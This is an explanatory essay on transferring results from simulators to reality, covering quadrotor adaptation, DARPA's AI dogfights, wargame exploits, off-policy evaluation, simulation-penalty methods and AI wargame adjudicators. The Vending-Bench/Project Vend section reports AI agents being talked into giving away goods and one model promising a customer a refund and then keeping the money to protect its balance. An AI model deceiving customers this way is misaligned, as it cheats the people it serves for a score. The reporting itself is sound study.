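A robot can also adapt while it operates. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a quadrotor that uses its flight data to keep correcting a simple flight model and retrains its policy in the corrected model. It adjusts to a new load or to wind within five seconds of training. Its hovering error was up to 81% lower than one established adaptive controller's and 55% lower than another's.

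These methods depend on several conditions that robot laboratories usually meet:

- The robot can repeat the task many times.
- Someone can return it to a starting position after each attempt.
- Engineers can see what happened and score it.
- A failure costs little.

Even robotics often fails to meet these conditions. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), most reinforcement learning stays in simulators because real data is scarce and the consequences of bad actions are unbearable. A war meets only part of the third condition, since a government usually learns whether it won.

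### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Air combat falls between laboratory robotics and strategy in how much real-world practice it allows, because pilots can rehearse it many times in real aircraft but can't fire live weapons at each other. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, who flew the simulator in a virtual-reality headset, never got a valid shot.

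DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) attribute Heron's success against the other programs largely to accurate gun attacks from the front in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They also acknowledge "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". The agent always had its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors can't guarantee. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations also lacked rules against overloading the aircraft's structure.

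Peacetime training rules would have barred the winning tactic. Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, while pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander explains that the rules prohibit frontal gunshots because of the collision risk. He estimates that a pilot has about three seconds to take such a shot and thinks a human would probably miss.

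But a tactic that is too dangerous to practise may still work in war. The frontal attack might be a real discovery that people missed because their rules kept them from trying it. Its success might also depend on perfect information, or on the simulator ignoring debris, since a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range can fly into the wreckage. The 5–0 result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

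DARPA next put agents from several developers into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it, with safety pilots on board who could take over. In the first flights, in December 2022, the agents fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16.

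Engineers added the missing structural limits before the live flights. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The commandant of the test pilot school told Defense One that his team could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

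One change concerned the aggressive style that had won the simulated contest. Pilots found that an agent closed in too fast for a gunshot and suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* claims immediate gains in precision and safety, but the company, which bought Heron in 2021, is describing its own product and gives no figures. People watched the agent fly, decided what was wrong and changed its training in simulation. The agent didn't learn in the air, unlike the robots of As and colleagues, which learned on the ground.

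The flights tested whether software could fly a real fighter close to another without breaking safety rules. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The commandant defined trust as achieving objectives while complying with established norms. The test is meaningful, but a pilot who obeys peacetime rules isn't doing everything possible to survive. Officials have also kept the win-loss record secret, so outsiders can't compare the agents' real performance with their simulated scores.

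The tests have since become more realistic. In May 2025 *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A still lacked. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the aircraft later made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights using live infrared data. By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a modified standard F-16. But DARPA (2026) says that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare.

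### Live exercises have their own errors

A staff can test parts of a strategic plan in a live exercise, with real troops and equipment but no real combat. If a plan needs two armoured columns to reach a town at the same time, the army can drive them over similar ground. Real vehicles use fuel and break down, and radio operators miss messages, so an exercise could expose a plan that works only because the wargame ignores these problems.

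The fighting is still simulated. American soldiers often train with MILES, a system in which a weapon emits a laser beam when it fires a blank, and sensors on the target register a hit. Leaves can stop the beam, but a rifle bullet will often go through them, so a bush that would only hide a soldier in war can protect him in the exercise. If commanders choose tactics by their exercise results, they could come to rely on cover that wouldn't stop a bullet, which would be simulation exploitation even though the soldiers and the forest are real.

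The organizers of an exercise can also restrict what the enemy does. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded Red. He sank 16 American ships in the simulation in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organizers restored the ships and limited what Red could do next. They had other things to test and troops waiting to take part, so restarting made sense. But Blue's later success was weak evidence of how its plan would do against an enemy free to repeat the attack.

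### Small actions and scored forecasts

Governments sometimes learn about an adversary by taking a small step that they can undo. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The governments had already planned talks, so Kennedy's announcement may not have caused the agreement. But it let him see how the Soviet government responded to a real concession, and a bad response would have done little harm.

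A strategy that works on a small scale may fail on a large one. Suppose Blue sends one ship near Red's coast ten times and Red does nothing. Red may be unwilling to fight at all, or it may intend to fight once five ships appear. The ten patrols are equally consistent with both explanations, so an eleventh won't show which is true, just as another 10-newton push would not have revealed the mass of the sled.

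Some actions are also harder to undo than they look. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft on a routine flight collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 crew members of the American aircraft for 11 days. Planners who rely on many small probes have to allow for one of them starting a crisis.

Forecasts are safer because the staff doesn't have to act on them. An adviser who recommends a campaign can also state the probability that an ally will open its ports by 1 May, or that supplies will take more than ten days to arrive. The Brier score of such a forecast is

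$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If events happen 60% of the time, an adviser who always says 90% averages 0.33, while one who says 60% averages 0.24. The score therefore penalizes unjustified confidence.

The main advantage is the number of results. A hundred forecasts could come due within a year, while a country may not fight one major war in a generation. If an adviser gives each of 100 independent events an 80% chance and only 60 happen, the shortfall is five standard errors, far too large to blame on luck. (Events in the same crisis tend to go wrong together, so a hundred related forecasts contain less information than that.)

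But an adviser can predict the early steps of a plan well and still be wrong about the last one. It may know how fast ports open and trucks move, yet wrongly believe that Red will surrender once it loses its capital. The staff can't score that belief without a war. Forecasting events under current policy also differs from forecasting what a new policy would cause. The staff can score the forecast "if Blue closes the strait, Red will withdraw" only if Blue closes the strait.

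### Replaying past crises

Historical cases show how wars and crises ended. A staff can give an adviser only the information a government had on a certain date, ask for a recommendation and predictions, and compare both with what happened. It can do this for many cases without risking anyone's life. The historical record also contains moves that the designers of a wargame might not think of, such as kamikaze attacks.

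An adviser tested on a historical crisis may already know how it ended, though. A language model that has read histories of the Cuban missile crisis can recommend a naval blockade without having worked out why it might succeed. Changing the names of the countries won't disguise the crisis much, since few others involve missiles on an island close to a superpower. Any test that uses well-known conflicts, as WARBENCH does, has to deal with this problem. Human experts also know how these conflicts ended, but they usually can't recall thousands of books about them.

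Using only events from after the model's training data ends is a better solution, but it leaves fewer cases, and governments keep many records of recent crises secret. Leaks can still occur if the model has internet access. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a search limited to earlier dates can still return later information. Even the choice of case can hint at how the crisis went, because historians write more about crises that nearly became wars than about those that fizzled out.

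Even if the adviser doesn't know how the case ended, the record shows only how the government's choice turned out, not what a different plan would have achieved.

### Why records of past decisions don't suffice

Statisticians have a method for judging a new rule by the results of an old one. Let $x_i$ be the situation in case $i$, $a_i$ the action that the government took and $r_i$ the result. If $\pi_{old}$ gives the probability that governments would take each action and $\pi_{new}$ the probability that the new advice would recommend it, the estimated value of the advice is

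$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{new}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{old}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

The fraction gives more weight to actions that the advice favours and governments rarely took. On average this corrects for the difference between the two, because the old probability cancels:

$$\sum_a \pi_{old}(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{new}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{old}(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_{new}(a \mid x)\,r(x,a).$$

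Suppose governments faced 100 similar crises. They negotiated in 90 and succeeded in 54 of those, and they imposed a blockade in the other ten and succeeded in seven. New advice would choose each action half the time. Each negotiation then gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each blockade a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{54 \times 0.56 + 7 \times 5}{100} \approx 65\%.$$

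This is a sensible estimate, but the ten blockades now carry as much total weight as the ninety negotiations. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 100 cases contain only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. For advice that always recommends a blockade, the estimate is 70% and uses only the ten blockade cases. If one more of those ten had succeeded, the estimate would be ten points higher.

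If the advice recommends a cyberattack that no government has tried in such a crisis, $\pi_{old}$ is zero, the cancellation fails, and no choice of weights can fill in the missing result. The overlap condition excludes such cases by requiring that, in every kind of situation, the old decision-makers sometimes took each action the new advice would recommend. Training in a wargame is attractive partly because it may find strategies that nobody has tried, but past records can't evaluate those strategies.

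The problem gets worse when a plan has a series of decisions. If past governments made the recommended choice half the time at each of ten steps, then on average only one record in 1,024 will match the whole plan.

Even with good overlap, the staff has to know why governments chose as they did. If governments imposed blockades mainly when the enemy was already weak, blockades will look more effective than they are. A company can record the probability of each choice its advertising software makes, but nobody recorded the probability that a cabinet would choose a blockade, so analysts have to estimate it from documents that may leave out the real reasons.

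### A simulated shop and a real one

The company Andon Labs has tested AI agents in both a simulated business and a real one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, which involved ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. The AI company Anthropic then worked with Andon Labs on Project Vend, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025.

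| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the best in the original test) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula for demand | Mostly Anthropic staff, who could message the agent |
| Starting money | $500 | About $1,000 |
| Trials | Five | One |
| Final net worth | $2,218 on average | Under $800 |

The models, starting money, number of trials, and available tools and goods all differed between the simulation and the shop, so the difference between a large profit and a loss can't be attributed to the reality gap alone. One of the five simulated runs also ended slightly below its starting money, so a single losing month isn't strong evidence that the simulator was wrong. Measuring the gap would require running the same model several times in the shop and in a simulation of that shop.

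The two set-ups do support the narrower conclusion that Vending-Bench has a structural error. Anthropic's staff talked the agent into discounts and sometimes free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The simulator could not have revealed how easily a customer could persuade the agent to give up its profit, because its customers buy more or less depending on price, season and weather but can't bargain.

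Agents also lost track of their situation during long tasks in both the simulator and the office. One simulated run ended with the agent trying to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In the office, the agent claimed that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. The simulated failure was thus some warning of the kind that occurred in the office.

Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to build *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), which includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Engineers correct a robot's simulator in a similar way after watching the real robot. The new version still allows questionable tactics. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a simulated customer a refund and then kept the money to protect its balance. A real shop that did this regularly would probably lose more in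 sales than it saved in refunds.

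## Discounting results where the simulator is unreliable

Engineers can use a simulator without correcting its errors if they have some evidence of where its results are unreliable and rely less on those results. A few trials on the robot provide the best evidence. A military staff usually has only disagreement between wargames or the judgement of its officers to go on.

### Learning which gaits transfer

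*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes experiments with a small four-legged robot. Two numbers determined the robot's gait, and each gait's score was the distance the robot walked in ten seconds. An evolutionary algorithm searched for gaits in simulation. Over ten runs, the best gaits it found averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot.

The gaits varied in only two numbers, so the group could map the whole range. They tested 5,500 gaits on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator's map had four main peaks, while the robot's seemed to have only one important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. But many other gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as gaits tuned by hand. The search therefore had to stay in the part of the map where the simulator was accurate.

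The transferability approach does this by learning to predict how closely the robot will match the simulator:

1. Run a few gaits on the robot and measure how far each real path departs from the simulated one.
2. Use these trials to estimate the mismatch for every other gait.
3. Search the simulator for gaits that combine a high score with a small estimated mismatch.
4. Every 20 generations, run the most unusual gait of the current population on the robot and update the estimate.
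5. At the end, choose the highest-scoring gait among those that should transfer well enough.

The estimate is a weighted average of the mismatches in the trials, in which similar gaits count more. If trial $i$ had a mismatch $m_i$ and its gait lies at a distance $d_i$ from the new one, a common form is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_i m_i/d_i^2}{\sum_i 1/d_i^2}.$$

For example, suppose one tried gait had a mismatch of 50 cm and another, twice as far from the new gait, had a mismatch of 10 cm. The estimated mismatch for the new gait is then 42 cm. Mouret's group described each gait by the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading in the simulator, so they could recognize an implausibly high bounce without a trial.

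*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that about ten trials on the robot were enough to find a gait that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The method also beat a search carried out entirely on the robot, which used 20 trials. About 1.5 m was possible both in simulation and in reality, so the method gave up some distance for a result that engineers could predict.

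Mouret and colleagues argue that learning to predict the real score from ten trials amounts to building a new simulator, whereas a simple rule, such as distrusting very fast leg movements, may be enough to recognize a doubtful gait. When they tried predicting the score, they did not do significantly better than by searching with the robot itself.

Their task was easy, with two parameters and many good gaits. The method also can't find a good gait if the simulator models it inaccurately. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) notes that, with this approach in general, the accuracy of the model still limits the design.

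A staff could copy the method for the parts of a plan that troops can rehearse. Suppose ten exercises show that the wargame predicts arrival times well for a single column but badly when two columns share a bridge. The staff could then mark down every plan that relies on a shared bridge, including plans nobody has rehearsed. It should choose the exercises during the search, as Mouret's group chose its trials, so that they cover the manoeuvres the leading plans depend on. But exercises can't show how far to trust the wargame's prediction of whether Red will surrender.

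### A penalty for disagreement

Without any trials, engineers can compare several models with one another. In model-based reinforcement learning, a policy trains in a learned simulator, as the Doom controllers did. A pessimistic version learns several models from the same recordings. Where the recordings are plentiful, the models usually predict much the same next state. Where they are sparse, each model fills the gap differently. The algorithm therefore reduces the reward $r$ for an action $a$ in state $s$ by a penalty:

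$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures how much the models disagree and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, goes further and ends the simulated run with a low reward as soon as the models disagree too much.

A staff can do the same with plans if it has several independently built wargames. Suppose three of them give the following estimates of the chance of success. Disagreement is the largest difference between any estimate and the average.

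| | Wargame 1 | Wargame 2 | Wargame 3 | Average | Disagreement | Average minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Plan B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Plan A has the higher average, but with a penalty weight of 1 the staff chooses B. The two plans tie at a weight of 0.4, so any larger weight favours B. Engineers can adjust the weight by trying the resulting policies on the robot, but a staff has to pick it by judgement. An officer who likes plan A therefore has a reason to argue for a weight of 0.3, which would favour A.

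The penalty does give a guarantee if disagreement is a good enough guide to error. Let $\bar{J}(a)$ be a plan's average score, $D(a)$ the disagreement about it and $V(a)$ its real value. Suppose that the average is never wrong by more than $\lambda D(a)$. Then the penalized score $\bar{J}(a) - \lambda D(a)$ can't exceed the plan's real value. For the truly best plan $a^*$, it also can't be lower than $V(a^*) - 2\lambda D(a^*)$. The chosen plan $\hat{a}$ has a penalized score at least as high as that of $a^*$, so

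$$V(\hat{a}) \ge V(a^*) - 2\lambda D(a^*).$$

With the penalty, the most the staff can lose depends only on how much the wargames disagree about the best plan, whereas without it a large error about any plan on the list could mislead them. In the example, the staff loses at most 0.10 by following the penalized scores if B is really the best plan, but the limit rises to 0.60 if A is the best, which is too high to offer much assurance.

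Pessimism therefore works against plans that are good but hard to assess. It even penalizes a plan for doing unusually well in one wargame. A plan that scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90 averages 0.70, but the discount lowers it to 0.50, below what any of the wargames predicted. Roboticists can avoid this by looking only at bad results. EPOpt, a method that Muratore and colleagues used for comparison, trains a policy on the simulators where the policy does worst. In their simulated tests, it performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

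The guarantee fails when the wargames share an error. Suppose plan A scores only 0.50 in the third wargame because that game alone models fuel. Its designers want it to run faster, so they replace its supply rules with those of the first game. Plan A now scores 0.95 in all three, the disagreement falls to zero, and its penalized score rises from 0.50 to 0.95. It beats plan B at any penalty weight, although nothing about the war has changed. As with variants that share an error, the agreement is weak evidence that the plan would work. Wargames from different teams can also share an assumption if the teams took it from the same manual.

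### Training rivals on fresh simulators

SPOTA, the method that Muratore's group built around the simulation optimization bias, tests whether a policy depends too much on the simulators it happened to train on. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets. On each one, train a rival, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each rival in that rival's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record the rival's lead.
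4. Calculate a cautious upper estimate of the average lead.
5. Stop if the estimate is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise begin again with more simulators.

The rivals have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If they still can't beat the candidate by much, the candidate is probably close to the best policy for simulators of that kind. The test needs a lot of simulated data. With ten rivals, each using as many simulators as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the data goes into training the policy that engineers will put on the robot.

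Muratore and colleagues tried SPOTA on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. They ran each policy 40 times on the first and ten times on the second. Policies trained on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. SPOTA's policies mostly worked on both machines. So did EPOpt's, which were also trained on varied simulators but without SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for varying the simulator than for the stopping rule.

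All the policies lost more performance on the cart. The researchers suspect that effects missing from their model, such as wear on a plastic gear, caused the loss. Comparing the candidate with its rivals can't reveal such an effect, because none of their simulators includes it.

A staff could borrow the idea by giving a second team new wargame variants and asking for the best plan it can find. If that team's plan beats the original by a wide margin on the new variants, the original was probably fitted too closely to the old ones. This would take at least as much work as the original planning.

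### A second physics engine

Engineers can also train a policy in one physics engine and test it in another. Each engine calculates contact differently, so a robot that gains speed from a collision bug in the first will probably lose that advantage in the second. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two simulators to evolve whole-body motions for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Humanoid-Gym, a 2024 training framework, includes a step that moves policies from the engine Isaac Gym to MuJoCo before anyone tries them on a robot.

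A failure in the second engine doesn't show which engine is wrong. A policy that holds a cup in Isaac Gym might drop it in MuJoCo because MuJoCo lets objects creep out of a grip. Engineers have to look at the motion to decide which result is more realistic. Success in both engines is also weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers usually load the same description of the robot into both. If that file gives the wrong mass for a leg, the policy is trained and tested with the same wrong mass, so the test won't reveal the error.

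A staff can do the equivalent by replaying the winning plan in a wargame from another maker. The test is more useful if someone first checks that the two games don't take their weapon ranges and loss rates from the same table.

### How a held-out wargame wears out

Planners can keep a second wargame out of training and selection and use this held-out game only to check the resulting advice. The first result for a plan is the most trustworthy. If the plan does badly, planners will want to revise it and test it again, and the held-out game then gradually becomes part of the search for a better plan.

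Suppose a plan is really worth 50 points, and revisions change only how well it suits the quirks of the held-out game, so that each version's score varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If the staff keeps the highest-scoring version, its average score will be as follows.

| Versions tried | Best held-out score | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 50 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 50 |
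| 100 | 62.5 | 50 |

Real planners could overfit to the game faster than the table suggests, because they learn why a plan failed as well as its score. If Red's reserves arrived on day six and stopped the attack, planners will design the next version to finish on day five.

SPOTA avoids the problem by drawing new simulators in every round, which takes little compute. A staff that owns three wargames can't do that. It can hold one back for the final version of the plan and accept the result. It can also limit what planners learn from the held-out game. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed such a scheme for statistical data in *The reusable holdout* (2015). If the held-out score roughly matches the ordinary one, the analyst learns only that it does. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. A separate office could run the held-out wargame under the same rule and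 report only "no large difference" for most plans.

Repeated use may wear out a held-out test more slowly in practice than in theory. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image-recognition programs. The programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed, and the group found little sign that repeated testing had caused the drop. That is reassuring for large tests like ImageNet's, which had 50,000 photographs, but a held-out wargame may have only one scenario.

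### Forbidding moves outside the plan

A staff can also limit what the search can try. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, did this in ReLeGSim, a battalion-level simulation they built at Airbus with the German armed forces. A planner draws attack arrows on a map and sets details such as which units attack and which give supporting fire. A trained agent then carries out the plan in many simulated battles, and the planner compares success rates, losses and duration across plans.

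The results are evidence about the plan only if the agent follows it. The researchers first gave the agent extra reward for staying near its assigned path and penalized it for leaving. This didn't work reliably. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code, its terms conflicted, and the agent's behaviour became hard to predict.

A penalty discourages the agent from leaving the path but doesn't prevent it. If a shortcut carries a 5-point penalty but raises the expected reward for capturing the target by 8, the agent takes the shortcut. Möbius's group therefore switched to hard masking, which removes forbidden actions. If the agent would choose three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the plan forbids the first, the program sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The researchers report that masking enforced the plan better and let them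 use a much simpler reward, but they give no figures for the comparison.

They also had the agent imitate rule-based programs that follow established military tactics, which sped up early training. Imitation could also help because doctrine comes partly from real wars, so its mistakes are probably different from the simulator's. An agent that starts from doctrine is therefore less likely to start from an exploit, though further training can still lead it to one.

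Masking doesn't reliably remove exploits, because the simulator can still be wrong about the actions that remain. For example, an agent that keeps to its assigned road can still benefit if the simulator ignores fuel. The frequency limit on the robotic fish worked because it kept the policy in a range where engineers had compared the simulator with real water. The limits in ReLeGSim come from the planner's arrows, which may run through parts of the simulation that nobody has checked.

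Even the plan could contain an exploit. Möbius and colleagues first trained the agent without a plan, mapped the routes it preferred and used these maps to help create new plans. If the agent preferred a route because of a simulator error, a planner might draw an arrow along it, and the mask would then force every later agent to use it.

Limits also block good ideas. Möbius's group acknowledges that masking can hide the best strategy if it requires leaving the path for a while, for example to avoid a threat. Restricting a search to doctrine carries the same risk on a larger scale. Before the 1950 landing at Inchon, American naval planners objected to the extreme tides, the narrow channel and the sea walls. A program restricted to recommended landing sites would have rejected Inchon, yet the landing succeeded. People remember Inchon because it worked, so it is weak evidence of how often unorthodox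 plans succeed.

Whether a ban makes sense depends on how often that happens. Suppose the best orthodox plan is worth 60. A search without limits finds an unorthodox winner, which is worth 80 if it is a real discovery and 20 if it exploits the wargame. If the probability of a real discovery is $q$, the unorthodox plan is worth more on average when

$$80q + 20(1-q) > 60,$$

that is, when $q$ is above two-thirds. After a long search in an unchecked simulator, few officers would be that confident. But they don't have to choose between banning such plans and trusting them. They can run the search with and without the limits, then have specialists examine the moves that account for the difference in score.

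The paper does not show how ReLeGSim's results compare with real operations. Möbius's group leaves the transfer of trained policies to future work, as well as how well those policies handle unfamiliar scenarios in the simulation itself.

### Panels of adjudicators

Some of the errors in a wargame come from the adjudicator. A staff may be able to reduce them by using several adjudicators whose mistakes differ. If three adjudicators are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when all three learned the same mistakes.

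In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) tested AI adjudicators on 378 actions from nine scripted games. For each action, a player claimed a chance of success, the adjudicator set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the adjudicator. In one example, a player claims a 60% chance and rolls 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the same action fails.

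A panel of four AI models from different developers, ruling by the median, changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Twenty-four failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. A staff that checked only the overall success rate would hardly notice the changes, even though they could decide which plan wins.

Disagreement within the panel did not predict these changes. The panel differed from the rulebook on 9.1% of the actions on which the four models were close together and on 10.5% of those on which they were far apart. The correlation between the panel's spread and a changed outcome was 0.02. In 1,511 rulings, no model took the option of saying it was unsure. This is evidence against a penalty that relies on disagreement, but it isn't conclusive, because a departure from the rulebook isn't necessarily an error and Epstein had no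 correct answers to compare the rulings with.

A staff that penalizes disagreement between models has to compare their overall chances of success, because the separate numbers behind those chances can exaggerate the disagreement. On one action, the four models set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12, but they also added different bonuses to the roll. The resulting chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%.

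Removing one of the panel's four members changed only 3.8% of outcomes. A single model that set targets freely changed 13.5 to 15.9% of its outcomes when it ruled on the same actions again. When it could only adjust the rulebook's number, it changed 2.9 to 6.1%. Epstein didn't rerun the panel, so the panel's consistency between runs is unknown. Still, a second run would help a staff find random variation in its rulings, and making the judge start from the rulebook's number would help reduce it.

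None of this measures shared error. The four models come from different companies, but they may have learned from much the same text, and Epstein reached all of them through a single service. In a separate test of his on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems gave the same answer to a question and an AI auditor agreed with them, but the official source showed that they were all wrong. This single case shows that unanimous AI judges can be wrong, but not how often.

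Epstein also counted how many rulings each of the exercise's conclusions depended on. One conclusion depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run. Another depended on 15 and held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. The same count would be useful for advice. If a plan wins only because of one ruling, such as a ruling that Red's government gives up once its capital falls, specialists can examine that ruling closely. They could never do that for all the rulings in a long search.

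*Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 report by the American research organization CNA, recommends recording the main assumptions behind each ruling. With such records from several wargames, a staff could see where the wargames agree only because they share an assumption. Epstein plans a more direct check, in which two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. If the humans consistently differ from the whole panel in the same direction, that would be the first sign in his data of an error the models share, though the shared error could instead be the humans'.
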